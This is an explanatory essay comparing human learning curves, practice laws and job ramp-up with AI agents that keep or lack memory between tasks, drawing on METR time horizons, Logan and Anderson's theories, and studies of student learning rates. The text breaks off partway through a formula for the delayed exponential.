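# Human learning curves and job ramp-up as baselines for AI agents that learn from experience

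## What is being compared: practised people, new hires and agents that start from nothing

A learning curve plots performance (time, errors, output or score) against amount of experience. Psychologists have drawn such curves since the 1880s and aircraft engineers since the 1930s. Employers know a looser version as the weeks or months it takes a new hire to become as useful as their colleagues. Researchers who test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now need these curves too, because they often grade an agent against the time a person takes for the same work, and that time depends heavily on the person's experience. Many agents, however, retain nothing from one task to the next.

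*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from a code repository at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do and where most of the team works. A program that draws a plot kept stopping with an error because the folder where it tried to save the picture did not exist. The fix was to add a step that creates the folder. One of the people who maintain the repository took 5 minutes. An outside contractor, a skilled professional, took 81 minutes, and reviewers gave both fixes full marks. Agents built on three models from 2024 produced an acceptable fix in some attempts and not in others.

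The maintainer here is an insider, someone who already has the context of a task. Context is knowledge specific to one workplace, codebase or project that general skill does not supply. The contractor is a baseliner, someone whom researchers pay to attempt benchmark tasks so that they can compare AI results with human ones. The slowdown factor is the newcomer's time divided by the insider's. In this case it is 81/5, or about 16, and it ranged from about 5 to 18 over the few repairs that METR timed this way.

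The contractors and the agents fell short of the maintainers for different reasons. Contractors often did not know the tools and techniques in use. One of their questions was "what is DVC?" (software that tracks data files and reruns the steps of an analysis). Kwa and colleagues observed that the models were familiar with the tools but appeared to have trouble with the larger context that work in a real codebase requires. Whether an agent is "as good as a human" at this repair therefore depends on which human it is compared with. An agent that needed half an hour would be far quicker than the contractor and six times slower than the maintainer.

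### What an agent keeps from one task to the next

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this as a function p(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the text so far and *y* is a possible continuation. The probabilities depend only on *x* and the model's weights, a very large set of numbers set in training and unchanged by ordinary use, so yesterday's conversation has no effect on today's answer unless it is included in *x*.

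Developers turn a model into an agent by putting it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its actions and controls what it can read again later. *Memorix* (2026) describes a loop that starts when the model writes a request, such as a request to run a test. The harness runs the test and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. This repeats until the task ends. The text the model can take into account at any moment is its context window, which has a maximum length.

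Knowledge can therefore reach a new task by a few routes, which differ in what they can carry. The weights bring general skill and particular facts from the training text, so an agent may know the layout of a famous open-source library that it has never opened. This makes learning hard to measure, because a better score on a familiar task may reflect recall rather than learning. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with invented text games whose hidden rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not.

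Within a single task, the context window serves as the agent's working memory. An agent that has seen a command fail can avoid it ten steps later. This is learning of a sort, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the window. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) notes that the model must reprocess every token (a word or piece of a word) in the window at each step, which costs money, and that a long-running agent eventually needs facts from further back than the window reaches.

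Saved notes let an agent keep knowledge after a session ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window, into which the harness loads instruction files that people wrote and notes that the agent wrote for itself from the corrections it received. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature for the Codex agent, which users have to switch on. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a variant called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions on a schedule and reorganises the stored notes between tasks. Duke University's teaching page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* gives an example of what gets lost without notes. Late in a session, a user types "Make the chart clearer". The request depends on earlier decisions about which data file holds the full totals and whether the current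 year is partial, and a new session will have those only if someone wrote them into the project's files.

The harness can load notes in full only if they are short. Designers keep larger records, such as logs of past actions, in an external store, and the harness searches it and copies a few entries into the context window. This search can miss the right record. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not be the record worded most like the question. Each round of summarizing also tends to drop rare details, such as an instruction never to touch the live database.

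Du describes an agent with memory in two equations. The agent's action is *a* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*), where π is the model with its fixed weights, *x* the latest input, *M* the stored memory, R the operation that reads from it and *g* the current goals. After the action, the memory becomes U(*M*, *x*, *a*, *o*, *r*), where U is the operation that writes to memory and tidies it, *o* the result of the action and *r* any signal of success. In a cold start, the agent begins a task with nothing retained from earlier tasks, so *M* starts empty but π is unchanged.

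An agent that starts cold still has the general skill in its weights, and it can read the project's documentation, though it has to do so every time. Du imagines a debugging assistant that spends each Monday rediscovering the directory layout and then retries the fix that broke the build on Friday. A human newcomer goes through that first day only once. The contractor who spent 81 minutes on the missing folder would bring some knowledge of DVC and the repository to a second repair, while an agent without memory would know no more than it did at the start of the first. A first-day contractor may be a fair comparison for the agent's first task but a poor one for its fiftieth.

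### Three meanings of "experience"

A learning curve plots performance against experience, which can mean at least three different things. A person can repeat one task, such as folding the same paper figure a hundred times. They can work through a family of related tasks, such as folding a hundred different figures, which share general methods but no single sequence of moves. Or they can learn the context of a workplace, such as who decides what, which of two similar files is out of date, and why the obvious fix failed last year.

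Li and colleagues' games include both repetition of a single task and practice on a family of related tasks. Half of the games are identical in every episode (one complete attempt). In the other half, the characters, objects or layouts change between episodes but the underlying rule does not, so memorising a winning sequence helps little. Improving at the identical games is therefore evidence of a different ability from improving at the changing ones, even if the two learning curves look alike.

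People get better at a kind of work through practice, whether by repeating one task or working on a family of tasks, and they mostly keep that gain when they change employers. Context is largely knowledge of facts about one place, and much of it is useless elsewhere. Most of the confusion about human baselines comes from treating practice and context as the same thing. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, so they have had plenty of practice, but they don't know the history of the particular project. Context can also be easier to pass on. A colleague can explain a piece of it in a sentence ("that script needs the folder to exist first"), whereas nobody learns to type fluently just by reading instructions. This is presumably why Anthropic advises users to write an instruction file when "a new teammate would need the same context to be productive". Some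 context is harder to share, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, among the things that real work draws on and benchmark tasks leave out.

The boundary between practice and context is not clean. DVC is a public tool, and someone who learns it on one project can use it on another, so a contractor who has never heard of it lacks practice in a kind of work. Knowing that this repository uses DVC, and for which steps, is context. The 81 minutes include some of both, and a slowdown factor alone doesn't show how much of each.

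### Start, rate and asymptote

A simple learning curve has three parameters: the starting level, the rate of improvement, and the asymptote, which is the level the curve approaches but does not pass. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to prepare a report the first time and could never do it in less than 20, however much they practised. The removable time is then 40 minutes. Suppose also that each doubling of practice removes a quarter of the removable time that is left, the pattern psychologists call the power law of practice. The table compares this invented clerk with two invented agents, one that has a cold start every time and one that keeps notes.

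| Attempt | Clerk (minutes) | Agent with a cold start each time (minutes) | Agent that keeps notes (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 43 | 40 | 33 |
| 8 | 37 | 40 | 31 |
| 16 | 33 | 40 | 31 |
| 64 | 27 | 40 | 30 |
| Asymptote | 20 | 40 | 30 |

A single human time can't show how the comparison changes with practice. On the first attempt, both agents are faster than the clerk. By the sixth, the clerk has overtaken the agent without memory, whose time stays constant. The agent with notes starts faster than the clerk and improves at a faster rate, since each doubling of attempts cuts its removable time by half, compared with a quarter for the clerk. It still ends up slower than the clerk because its asymptote is higher.

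The amount of improvement is also different from the rate. Between the first attempt and the sixty-fourth, the clerk saves 33 minutes and the note-keeping agent saves 10. The agent closes the gap to its own limit faster, but it had less to gain. Li and colleagues therefore report how well a player does separately from how much the player improves. They measure level by the best score and the average score. They measure improvement by the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few, and by the slope of a straight line through all the scores. Suppose one player scores 70 in each of five episodes and another scores 20, 35, 50, 60 and 70. Both have a best score of 70. The steady player has the higher average (70 against 47) but no improvement, while the other gains 37.5 points on the first-to-last measure and 12.5 points per episode on the slope. Both measures of improvement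 still depend on how much room there was above the starting score, so neither isolates the rate.

Curves of time or cost fall with learning, while curves of score or output rise, so comparing them takes some care. In both cases a steep curve means fast progress, although people often say "a steep learning curve" to mean that something is hard to learn. Factory engineers usually state the rate of learning as a progress ratio, which is the time or cost per unit after cumulative output has doubled, divided by the time or cost per unit before. If the hundredth aircraft takes 1,000 hours of labour and the two-hundredth takes 800, the ratio is 0.8.

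For a job rather than a task, the corresponding idea is ramp-up, the period in which a new worker's output rises towards that of experienced colleagues. A support engineer might close 4 tickets a week at first and reach the team's usual 10 after 26 weeks. If output rises steadily, the shortfall averages 3 tickets a week, or 78 in all, which is nearly eight weeks of an experienced colleague's work. Ramp-up inherently mixes practice with context. An engineer who came from a rival firm with the same software would presumably ramp up faster than a graduate, but an employer who records only output couldn't tell why from those records alone.

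### Which human a benchmark has timed

METR's time horizon is the best-known way of putting AI agents on a human scale. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues have people, called baseliners, attempt each task, and use the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length *t* (two successes at 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes). Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and the researchers fit the curve p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where p is the agent's chance of success, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that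 take a baseliner two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can complete, and the agent may finish them in a fraction of the baseliner's time.

How long a task takes depends on who does it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a task's human time as the time that "a professional software engineer" needs, which fits both the maintainer and the contractor in the missing-folder example. METR more specifically defines a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. If the task had a slowdown factor of 6, an insider would need only 20 minutes. This conversion doesn't apply to every task, because METR designs most of its tasks to need little context, which should keep the factor small. Kwa and colleagues also note that the baseliners may be more skilled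 than the average engineer, which would shorten the measured times and counteract the slowdown from missing context.

Other benchmarks use different human baselines. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source projects, assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. That engineer is early on the learning curve between a first-day contractor and a maintainer. When timing starts also matters. For its shortest tasks, which last seconds, METR starts timing only after the person has read the general instructions, to exclude the time spent acquiring context.

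To interpret an agent's score in human terms, we need to know how fast people improve and where they level off, separating the effects of practice from those of context as far as the data allow. We also need to know how far along that learning curve people were when they set the times the benchmark uses.

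## Laboratory experiments on practice: the power law and its explanations

People get faster at almost anything they repeat, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The power law of practice turns this into a formula. If *T*(*n*) is the time a person takes on trial number *n*, then

*T*(*n*) = *A* + *B*(*n* + *E*)^(−*a*)

Here *A* is the asymptote, which in a simple laboratory task may be little more than the time needed to see a signal and press a key. *B* is the part of a complete beginner's time on the first trial that practice can remove. *E* is the person's practice before the first counted trial, measured in trials, and *a* is the rate of learning.

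For the invented clerk, whose time for a report falls from 60 minutes towards 20, *A* = 20, *B* = 40 and *E* = 0. Each doubling of practice leaves 75% of the removable time, so the rate *a* is 0.415 (2^(−0.415) ≈ 0.75). The table compares the clerk with an imaginary worker who has no asymptote and with a colleague who has the same ability but had already prepared nine such reports elsewhere.

| Trial | No asymptote, 60*n*^(−0.415) | Clerk, 20 + 40*n*^(−0.415) | Colleague, 20 + 40(*n* + 9)^(−0.415) |
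|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | 60 min | 35 min |
| 10 | 23 min | 35 min | 32 min |
| 100 | 9 min | 26 min | 26 min |
| 1,000 | 3 min | 22 min | 22 min |

When *A* and *E* are both zero, taking logarithms gives log *T* = log *B* − *a* log *n*, which is a straight line with slope −*a*. In the first column, every tenfold increase in practice multiplies the time by 0.38, so the points fall in equal steps on logarithmic axes. An asymptote flattens the right-hand end of the line, and earlier practice flattens the left-hand end. The colleague improves by only 3 minutes over ten reports and the clerk by 25, although they learn at the same rate. An observer who didn't know about the colleague's nine earlier reports might easily think the colleague was a slow learner.

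Under this formula, each further trial removes about *a*/(*n* + *E*) of the removable time that is left. The clerk's next report therefore removes roughly 4% of that time after ten reports and 0.4% after a hundred. If the fraction stayed constant, the curve would be an exponential, the main alternative to the power law. An explanation of the power law therefore has to show why the fraction shrinks.

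### The tasks behind the law

Early evidence for the power law came from mirror tracing, in which people trace the outline of a figure while seeing their hand only in a mirror. The psychologist G. S. Snoddy reported on this task in 1926, and Crossman found the same pattern in cigar making in 1959. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered these and other data sets, including studies of people learning to read inverted text and to scan a display for targets. They argued that the power function was accurate and general enough to count as a quantitative law of human skill.

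When Logan (1988) reviewed this work in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, psychologists were already using the law to screen theories, rejecting any that could not produce a power function. Most of the exponents in Newell and Rosenbloom's collection were below 1. With an exponent of 1, each doubling of practice would halve the removable time. With an exponent of 0.5, each doubling cuts it by 29%, and with 0.25, by 16%.

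Logan's own experiments give examples of such fits. In one, 24 people decided as fast as they could whether a string of four letters was an English word. They saw the same ten words and ten non-words in each of 16 blocks. In another, people checked equations such as "A + 2 = C", which is true because C is two letters after A. They checked each of 80 equations 72 times, over 12 sessions of 480 trials.

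| Task | Presentations per item | *A* (ms) | *B* (ms) | *a* | Removable time lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising words | 16 | 485 | 101 | 0.75 | 40% |
| Rejecting non-words | 16 | 482 | 216 | 0.56 | 32% |
| True equations, adding 2 | 72 | 384 | 2,052 | 0.32 | 20% |
| True equations, adding 5 | 72 | 0 | 4,816 | 0.33 | 20% |

The zero in the last row is a reason for caution about fitted asymptotes, since nobody can read and answer an equation instantly. Seventy-two presentations were too few to show where the curve would level off. A short curve can also leave the rate uncertain. Logan obtained the values in the table by requiring the average time and its spread to fall with the same exponent. When he dropped that requirement for the non-words, the asymptote moved from 482 to 409 ms and the exponent from 0.56 to 0.33, but the typical error of the fit hardly changed.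 A fast learner close to a high asymptote and a slow learner far from a low one can produce nearly the same 16 points.

Longer practice records also depart from a smooth curve. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed task-completion times over a long period of practice at a simple assembly job. The power law was only a first approximation, and the departures from it formed slumps and breakthroughs that lasted many trials. A close analysis traced one slump to a mismatch between the worker's skill level and surroundings. This is a reason not to read too much into a temporary plateau, whether the learner is a human or an AI agent.

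### Chunking

Newell and Rosenbloom's explanation starts from the idea that people learn to handle several elements of a task as one unit, or chunk. For example, a person might face a row of eight lights, each on or off at random, and have to press the key under each light that is on. A beginner deals with the lights one at a time, which takes eight steps. Any two neighbouring lights can show four patterns, and someone who has learned the response to all four can deal with the row as four pairs, in four steps. A group of four lights has 16 patterns, and knowing the responses to those cuts the work to two steps. The whole row has 256 patterns, and a person who knew them all could respond in one step.

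The savings shrink as the chunks grow, from four steps to two and then to one. The opportunities for learning also become rarer. A particular pattern of a pair appears about once in 4 trials, a pattern of four lights once in 16, and a pattern of the whole row once in 256. The learner therefore improves more and more slowly, even if they are just as quick to form a chunk at the end as at the beginning.

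This produces a power law if a pattern of *s* elements recurs about once in *s*^*k* trials and the person learns it after seeing it once or a few times. After *n* trials, the largest familiar patterns contain about *n*^(1/*k*) elements. A task with *M* elements then takes *M* × *n*^(−1/*k*) steps, which is a power function with exponent 1/*k*.

The random lights do not meet this condition exactly. Each light added to a pattern doubles the wait for it to recur, so the size of the familiar patterns grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and in the long run the time falls more slowly than any power function. On this account, the shape of the learning curve depends partly on how often the task repeats its larger patterns, so the same person could have very different curves on two tasks.

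### A race between memories

Logan proposed a different mechanism. A child who is asked for 3 + 4 counts up on her fingers, which is slow but always works. After enough practice, she remembers that the answer is 7. Logan called the slow general method the algorithm, and he assumed that every encounter with a problem leaves a separate trace in memory. When the problem comes up again, the algorithm and the retrieval of each trace start at the same time, and the person answers with whichever finishes first.

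The race between traces explains why improvement slows. Suppose the time to retrieve a single trace is random and exceeds *t* with probability *S*(*t*). If *n* traces race independently, the chance that none has finished by time *t* is *S*(*t*)^*n*. In the simplest case *S*(*t*) = e^(−*wt*), where *w* is the retrieval rate, so this chance is e^(−*nwt*). That is the same distribution with a rate *n* times as high, so the average winning time falls as 1/*n*. This is a power function, but its exponent of 1 is larger than most measured exponents.

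Logan therefore turned to the Weibull distribution, whose shape can come closer to that of real reaction times. For this distribution, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*b*)^*c*), where *b* sets the scale and *c* the shape. With *n* traces it becomes exp(−*n*(*t*/*b*)^*c*), which is the original distribution with every time multiplied by *n*^(−1/*c*). If *c* is , for example, 2, the average time with four traces is half that with one, and halving it again takes sixteen. A new trace helps only when it is faster than all the existing ones, which happens less often as traces accumulate. Logan used a theorem about extreme values to extend the argument from these two distributions to positive times in general, though with few traces the power law may hold only roughly.

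Logan's algebra does not support his further suggestion that the exponent might be lower because people fail to store some encounters. If people store a fixed share *p* of their encounters, *n* becomes *pn*, which multiplies the removable time by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. The lower exponents have to come from the shape of the distribution.

In Logan's simulations, which used a range of speeds for both processes, the algorithm soon lost most races, winning 21% after 16 presentations and 16% after 32. The theory also predicts, as its competitors at the time did not, that the spread of a person's response times should shrink as a power of practice with the same exponent as the average. In the word task, forcing the two exponents to be equal made the fit worse by less than 2 milliseconds.

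In this theory, practice only adds to the stock of remembered solutions; it doesn't speed up the algorithm or the retrieval of any one trace. In that respect, Logan's learner resembles the agent in Du's equations, whose model stays fixed while its stored memory changes.

### Turning facts into procedures

In John Anderson's 1982 theory, by contrast, the method itself improves. A beginner knows the instructions for a task as facts and must consult them while working. For example, a geometry student who has learned that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match must still recall this statement, compare each part of it with the diagram and then draw the conclusion. Anderson represented such work as a series of productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that".

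Practice then compiles the facts into the rules. Compilation builds the fact into a rule of its own, so that seeing two matching sides and the angle between them leads straight to the conclusion. It also merges rules that regularly follow one another into a single larger rule. After that, practice tunes the rules by widening some, narrowing others and strengthening the ones that work. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of readers' notes, a rule in Anderson's model gains strength whenever it succeeds and loses some whenever it fails, and a general rule also gains strength when a more specific version of it is applied. Anderson thought that reaching reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice.

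Merging rules gives diminishing returns because each round leaves fewer rules to merge. If sixteen rules combine in pairs, the work falls to eight steps, then four, two and one. But each round halves the number of steps, so the decline is exponential.

Strengthening can explain the long tail of slow improvement late in practice. Suppose each use of a rule adds one unit of strength, and the time to apply the rule is inversely proportional to its strength. The second use then halves the time, while the hundredth shortens it by 1%. Suppose the units also fade, so that one added *t* trials ago is worth *t*^(−*d*), with *d* between 0 and 1. Total strength after *n* uses is then roughly proportional to *n*^(1−*d*), and the time falls roughly as *n*^(−(1−*d*)). With *d* = 0.5, four times as much practice halves the time.

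Anderson saw that a theory with successive stages might be expected to produce a learning curve with visible breaks. This is less of a problem if the number of rules falls roughly as *n*^(−*f*) with practice and the time per rule falls roughly as *n*^(−*g*). Total time is their product, so it falls roughly as *n*^(−(*f*+*g*)), which is also a power function. In the simple version above, however, only the strengthening follows a power function for long.

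### What carries over to a changed task

These theories were all built to produce the same curve, so a good fit to it can't show which one is right. Their predictions differ more clearly when the task changes. *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (Singley and Anderson, 1989) is part of a long tradition of changing the task to find out what a person has learned.

If practice builds chunks, a new task should benefit from the small patterns it shares with the old one. A person who sees a new arrangement of the eight lights would still know the pairs, and so would start at four steps instead of eight. If practice stores individual solutions, the person should solve new problems with the algorithm at its original speed. If practice compiles rules, the benefit should depend on how many rules the two tasks share, even if they have no problems in common.

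Logan and Stuart Klapp tested this with the alphabet equations. People usually begin that task by counting through the letters, and each extra letter adds about 400 to 500 ms to their response time. Participants trained on ten letters from one half of the alphabet, and by the twelfth session the number of letters to count made almost no difference to their response times. In the thirteenth session they received equations from the other half. Their times rose sharply, and each extra letter again added about 400 ms. They had learned the answers to the 80 problems they practiced but had barely improved at counting.

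For the most difficult equations, those that added 5, the curve broke at about the 24th presentation and then fell faster. Several participants said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. Logan, trying the task himself, had remembered "A + 5 = F" through the name of a psychologist, A. F. Sanders. When he fitted separate curves to the first 24 presentations of the true equations and the rest, the typical error dropped from 206 to 90 ms. None of the theories predicts such a break, because none includes a learner who notices that the current method is poor and looks for a better one.

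The poor transfer counts against any theory in which practice simply speeds up a general process. It is weaker evidence against Anderson's theory, because a rule such as "if the problem is A + 2, answer C" is as specific as any memory. Logan accepted that theories in which practice strengthens links could also predict item-specific learning, so he ran another experiment to separate them from his own. Some participants saw the same letter strings repeatedly, alternating between judging whether they were words and whether they could be pronounced. Among those who began with the word judgment, switching reduced the benefit of repetition. But these participants estimated how often each string had appeared just as well as people who had made the same judgment throughout. They seemed to have kept separate memories of the encounters, even when those memories did little to speed up their judgments.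 This is hard to explain if practice only changes the strength of a single link, which conflicting experiences would weaken.

Practice can even do harm when a task changes. Logan describes a 1977 experiment in which Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider trained people over many sessions to find certain letters among others. They then swapped the letters to find with the letters to ignore. Performance fell to the level of the first session, and people needed as many sessions as before to recover.

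Results from text editing are more encouraging. Singley and Anderson studied people who had learned one line editor, a program in which the user changes a document by typing commands for particular lines. These people did better when they moved to another line editor or to a screen editor, which displays the text and lets the user move around in it. They needed less total time, fewer keystrokes and fewer seconds per keystroke, and they left fewer errors. Singley and Anderson explained the results with a model in which people practise a general component of the skill alongside one specific to the program.

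The two sets of findings may differ because each kind of practice repeated something different. The alphabet task repeated the same 80 problems, so memorising them helped. Someone who edits documents rarely makes exactly the same correction twice, but has to find the place, choose a command and check the result every time. Most jobs presumably involve both kinds of repetition, so some of what looks like a maintainer's greater skill would be remembered answers to errors that have come up before.

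### How much learners differ

The experiments above mostly average over small groups of volunteers. Educational software records far more people, but usually only whether they answered correctly, not how long they took. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million practice interactions from nearly 7,000 learners. The 27 data sets came from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games in mathematics, science, language and computer science, for students from elementary school to college.

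Their model works with the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For student *i* practising skill *k*, in slightly simplified notation,

log-odds = (*θ* + *θᵢ* + *βₖ*) + (*δ* + *δᵢ* + *γₖ*) × *T*

where *T* is now the number of earlier attempts at that skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall average, an adjustment for the student and one for the skill. The second bracket is the learning rate, built in the same way. The model thus gives each student a straight line for each skill.

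After ordinary instruction such as lectures and reading, the typical student got about 65% of first attempts right. Each practice opportunity added 0.09 to the log-odds of a correct answer, or about two percentage points of accuracy at that level, and the typical student needed about seven opportunities to reach 80%. Students' starting knowledge varied widely. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 opportunities to reach 80%, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. For students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate, the figures were 8 and 7. Learning rates varied much more between skills than between students.

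Other large data sets have shown the same pattern. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found robust support for similar learning rates among more than 15,000 students who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examined over 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students who were weaker in mathematics started lower on topics that require it, but they improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

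Critics have focused on what the learning rate measures. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the reported rates are less alike than the word "astonishing" suggests. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018, a fifth of the typical rate of 0.09. Skycak also points out that measurement begins only after the initial instruction. A student who learns a lot from the lecture therefore appears in the model to have a high starting level, even if that student is simply a fast learner.

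Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, raise a more damaging problem. They refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 data sets and closely reproduced the original figures. In the 20 data sets where a comparison was possible, they then refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread of starting knowledge hardly changed (median −1.5%), but the estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118%.

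One likely reason is the shape of the curve. Real learning curves are usually steep at first and flatter later, so a straight line fitted to a student's first five attempts will be steeper than one fitted to a hundred. The records include both short and long practice sequences. In one college data set, 16% of the sequences contained 80% of the attempts, so the longest sequences dominated the result. Another likely reason is that the length of a sequence depends on how well the student is learning. Many programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners leave short records, while some students continue for a long time without improving. Lee and colleagues do not settle how much each factor contributes.

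They also fitted sequences of up to ten attempts separately from longer ones in the nine data sets that allowed it. In all nine, learning rates varied more in the short sequences. In a college language course, the standard deviation between students was 0.104, almost as large as the average rate of 0.109. At the tenth attempt, a student there who learned one standard deviation faster than average would be ahead by 0.94 log-odds, while a student who started with one standard deviation more knowledge than average would be ahead by 0.69. By the same calculation, differences in learning rate matter more than differences in starting knowledge in four of the nine data sets, and less in the other five. The evidence that people start at very different levels is therefore strong, but the evidence that they then learn at nearly the same speed is much weaker.

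Even the original claim applies to a rather favourable kind of practice. Koedinger has stressed that the students in these data were actively answering questions and got immediate feedback. A new employee, by contrast, may wait days to find out whether their work was any good.

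## Whether the average curve describes any individual

Newell and Rosenbloom based their case for the power law on 15 experiments. They averaged the participants' times in each one and fitted curves to the averages, and the power function fit better than the exponential every time. But an average curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), the psychologists Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that averaging had produced the power curve in this case, and that individuals mostly follow an exponential.

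The exponential is *T*(*n*) = *A* + *B*e^(−*rn*), where *A* is again the asymptote, *B* the removable time, *r* the learning rate and *n* the number of trials completed. Each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining removable time, whereas in the power law that fraction shrinks with practice. If the shrinking comes only from averaging, the theories in the last section explain something that doesn't happen in any individual learner.

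Heathcote and his colleagues took 17 data sets and fitted both functions separately to each person's times in each condition, which could be as narrow as a single test item. The tasks included searching a display, counting, mental arithmetic, alphabet equations and pressing keys in sequence. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that the exponential fitted better for most participants and conditions.

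### How averaging bends a curve

Two hypothetical clerks both start at 60 minutes per report, and their times fall exponentially toward 20 minutes, one at a rate of 0.5 and the other at 0.05. The last column of the table treats their average as a single clerk's curve and gives the share of the remaining time above 20 minutes that the next report removes.

| Reports completed | Fast clerk | Slow clerk | Average | Removed by the next report, in the average |
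|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min | 22% |
| 1 | 44 min | 58 min | 51 min | 18% |
| 5 | 23 min | 51 min | 37 min | 8% |
| 10 | 20 min | 44 min | 32 min | 5% |
| 20 | 20 min | 35 min | 27 min | 5% |
| 40 | 20 min | 25 min | 23 min | 5% |

This share stays constant for each clerk, at 39% for the fast one and 5% for the slow one. In the average it falls from 22% to 5%, because after ten reports the fast clerk has almost nothing left to gain and nearly all further improvement comes from the slow one. A psychologist who saw only the average would conclude that the ability to learn declines with practice.

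With two clerks, the average curve eventually becomes an exponential with the slow clerk's rate. For the average to keep following a power law, the group must include slower and slower learners, so that someone still has time to save however long practice continues. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, derived the mixture of learners that gives an exact power function. Their proof is about the probability of an error, but the same algebra applies to removable time.

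Suppose the learning rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that can have a single hump or fall steadily from zero. Its density is

*f*(*r*) = *r*^(*k*−1) e^(−*r*/*c*) / (Γ(*k*) *c*^*k*)

where *k* sets the shape, *c* sets the scale, and the gamma function Γ(*k*) helps to make the total probability equal to 1. The mean rate is *kc*. To find the average share of removable time left after *n* trials, multiply each learner's share, e^(−*rn*), by the density and integrate over all rates from zero upwards:

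∫ e^(−*rn*) *f*(*r*) d*r* = [1 / (Γ(*k*) *c*^*k*)] × ∫ *r*^(*k*−1) e^(−*r*(*n* + 1/*c*)) d*r*

The integral on the right has the standard value Γ(*k*) / (*n* + 1/*c*)^*k*. The two gamma functions cancel, which leaves

1 / (*c*^*k* (*n* + 1/*c*)^*k*) = (1 + *cn*)^(−*k*)

This is a power function with exponent *k*. It has the same form as the last section's formula, with 1/*c* as the amount of earlier practice, so a group of complete beginners can look like one person who has already done 1/*c* trials.

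The exponent of such an average, *k*, describes the mixture of learners. If their rates follow a gamma distribution, the standard deviation of the rates is 1/√*k* times their mean, so an exponent of 0.25 implies a standard deviation of twice the mean. When *k* is large, the learners are nearly alike and the average approaches an ordinary exponential. If students learn at nearly the same rate, as Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues claimed, averaging distorts the shape of the curve only a little. Lee and colleagues' larger estimates of the spread imply more distortion.

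The average curve is exactly a power function only if individual learning rates follow a gamma distribution, and exactly exponential only if everyone's rate is identical. But Murre and Chessa found that averages also soon become hard to distinguish from a power function when rates are spread evenly upwards from zero or along one half of a bell curve. In simulated experiments with 20 learning episodes and no noise, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential did once the group had more than a few learners. The effect weakens if a selection test has removed the slow learners and left a narrow range of rates, as could easily happen in a firm or a benchmark study.

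One person's learning curve can also be an average. A foreign-language student's error rate on each word may fall exponentially, but much faster for some words than for others. The student's overall error rate will then follow a power curve. So it matters that Heathcote and his colleagues separated conditions as well as people.

If individuals followed power functions, their average would tend towards a different formula, the log power function (*How averaging individual curves transforms their shape*, 2023). So even a perfect power law in group data would be poor evidence that the group's members follow power laws. Researchers sometimes try to avoid this distortion by averaging the logarithms of the times, which turns exponentials with different rates into an exponential with the mean rate. This works only if the times fall towards zero, or if the researcher knows each person's asymptote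 and subtracts it first.

### The exponential with a delay

The mathematics of averaging shows that group curves can't establish whether individuals follow a power function or an exponential. It doesn't show that individuals learn exponentially, and Heathcote's comparison of individual curves had two weaknesses. First, an exponential with an asymptote may fit better because it is more flexible and so better at fitting noise. Second, some people improve very little until they begin to answer from memory. A power function falls most steeply at the beginning, so a flat start counts against it more than against an exponential.

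Evans and colleagues, a team that included all three of the original critics, addressed both problems by reanalysing the same 17 data sets, which come from about 300 people. They added a delay to each function. The delayed exponential is

*T*(*n*) = *A* + *B*(*τ* + 1) / (*τ* + e^(*rn*))

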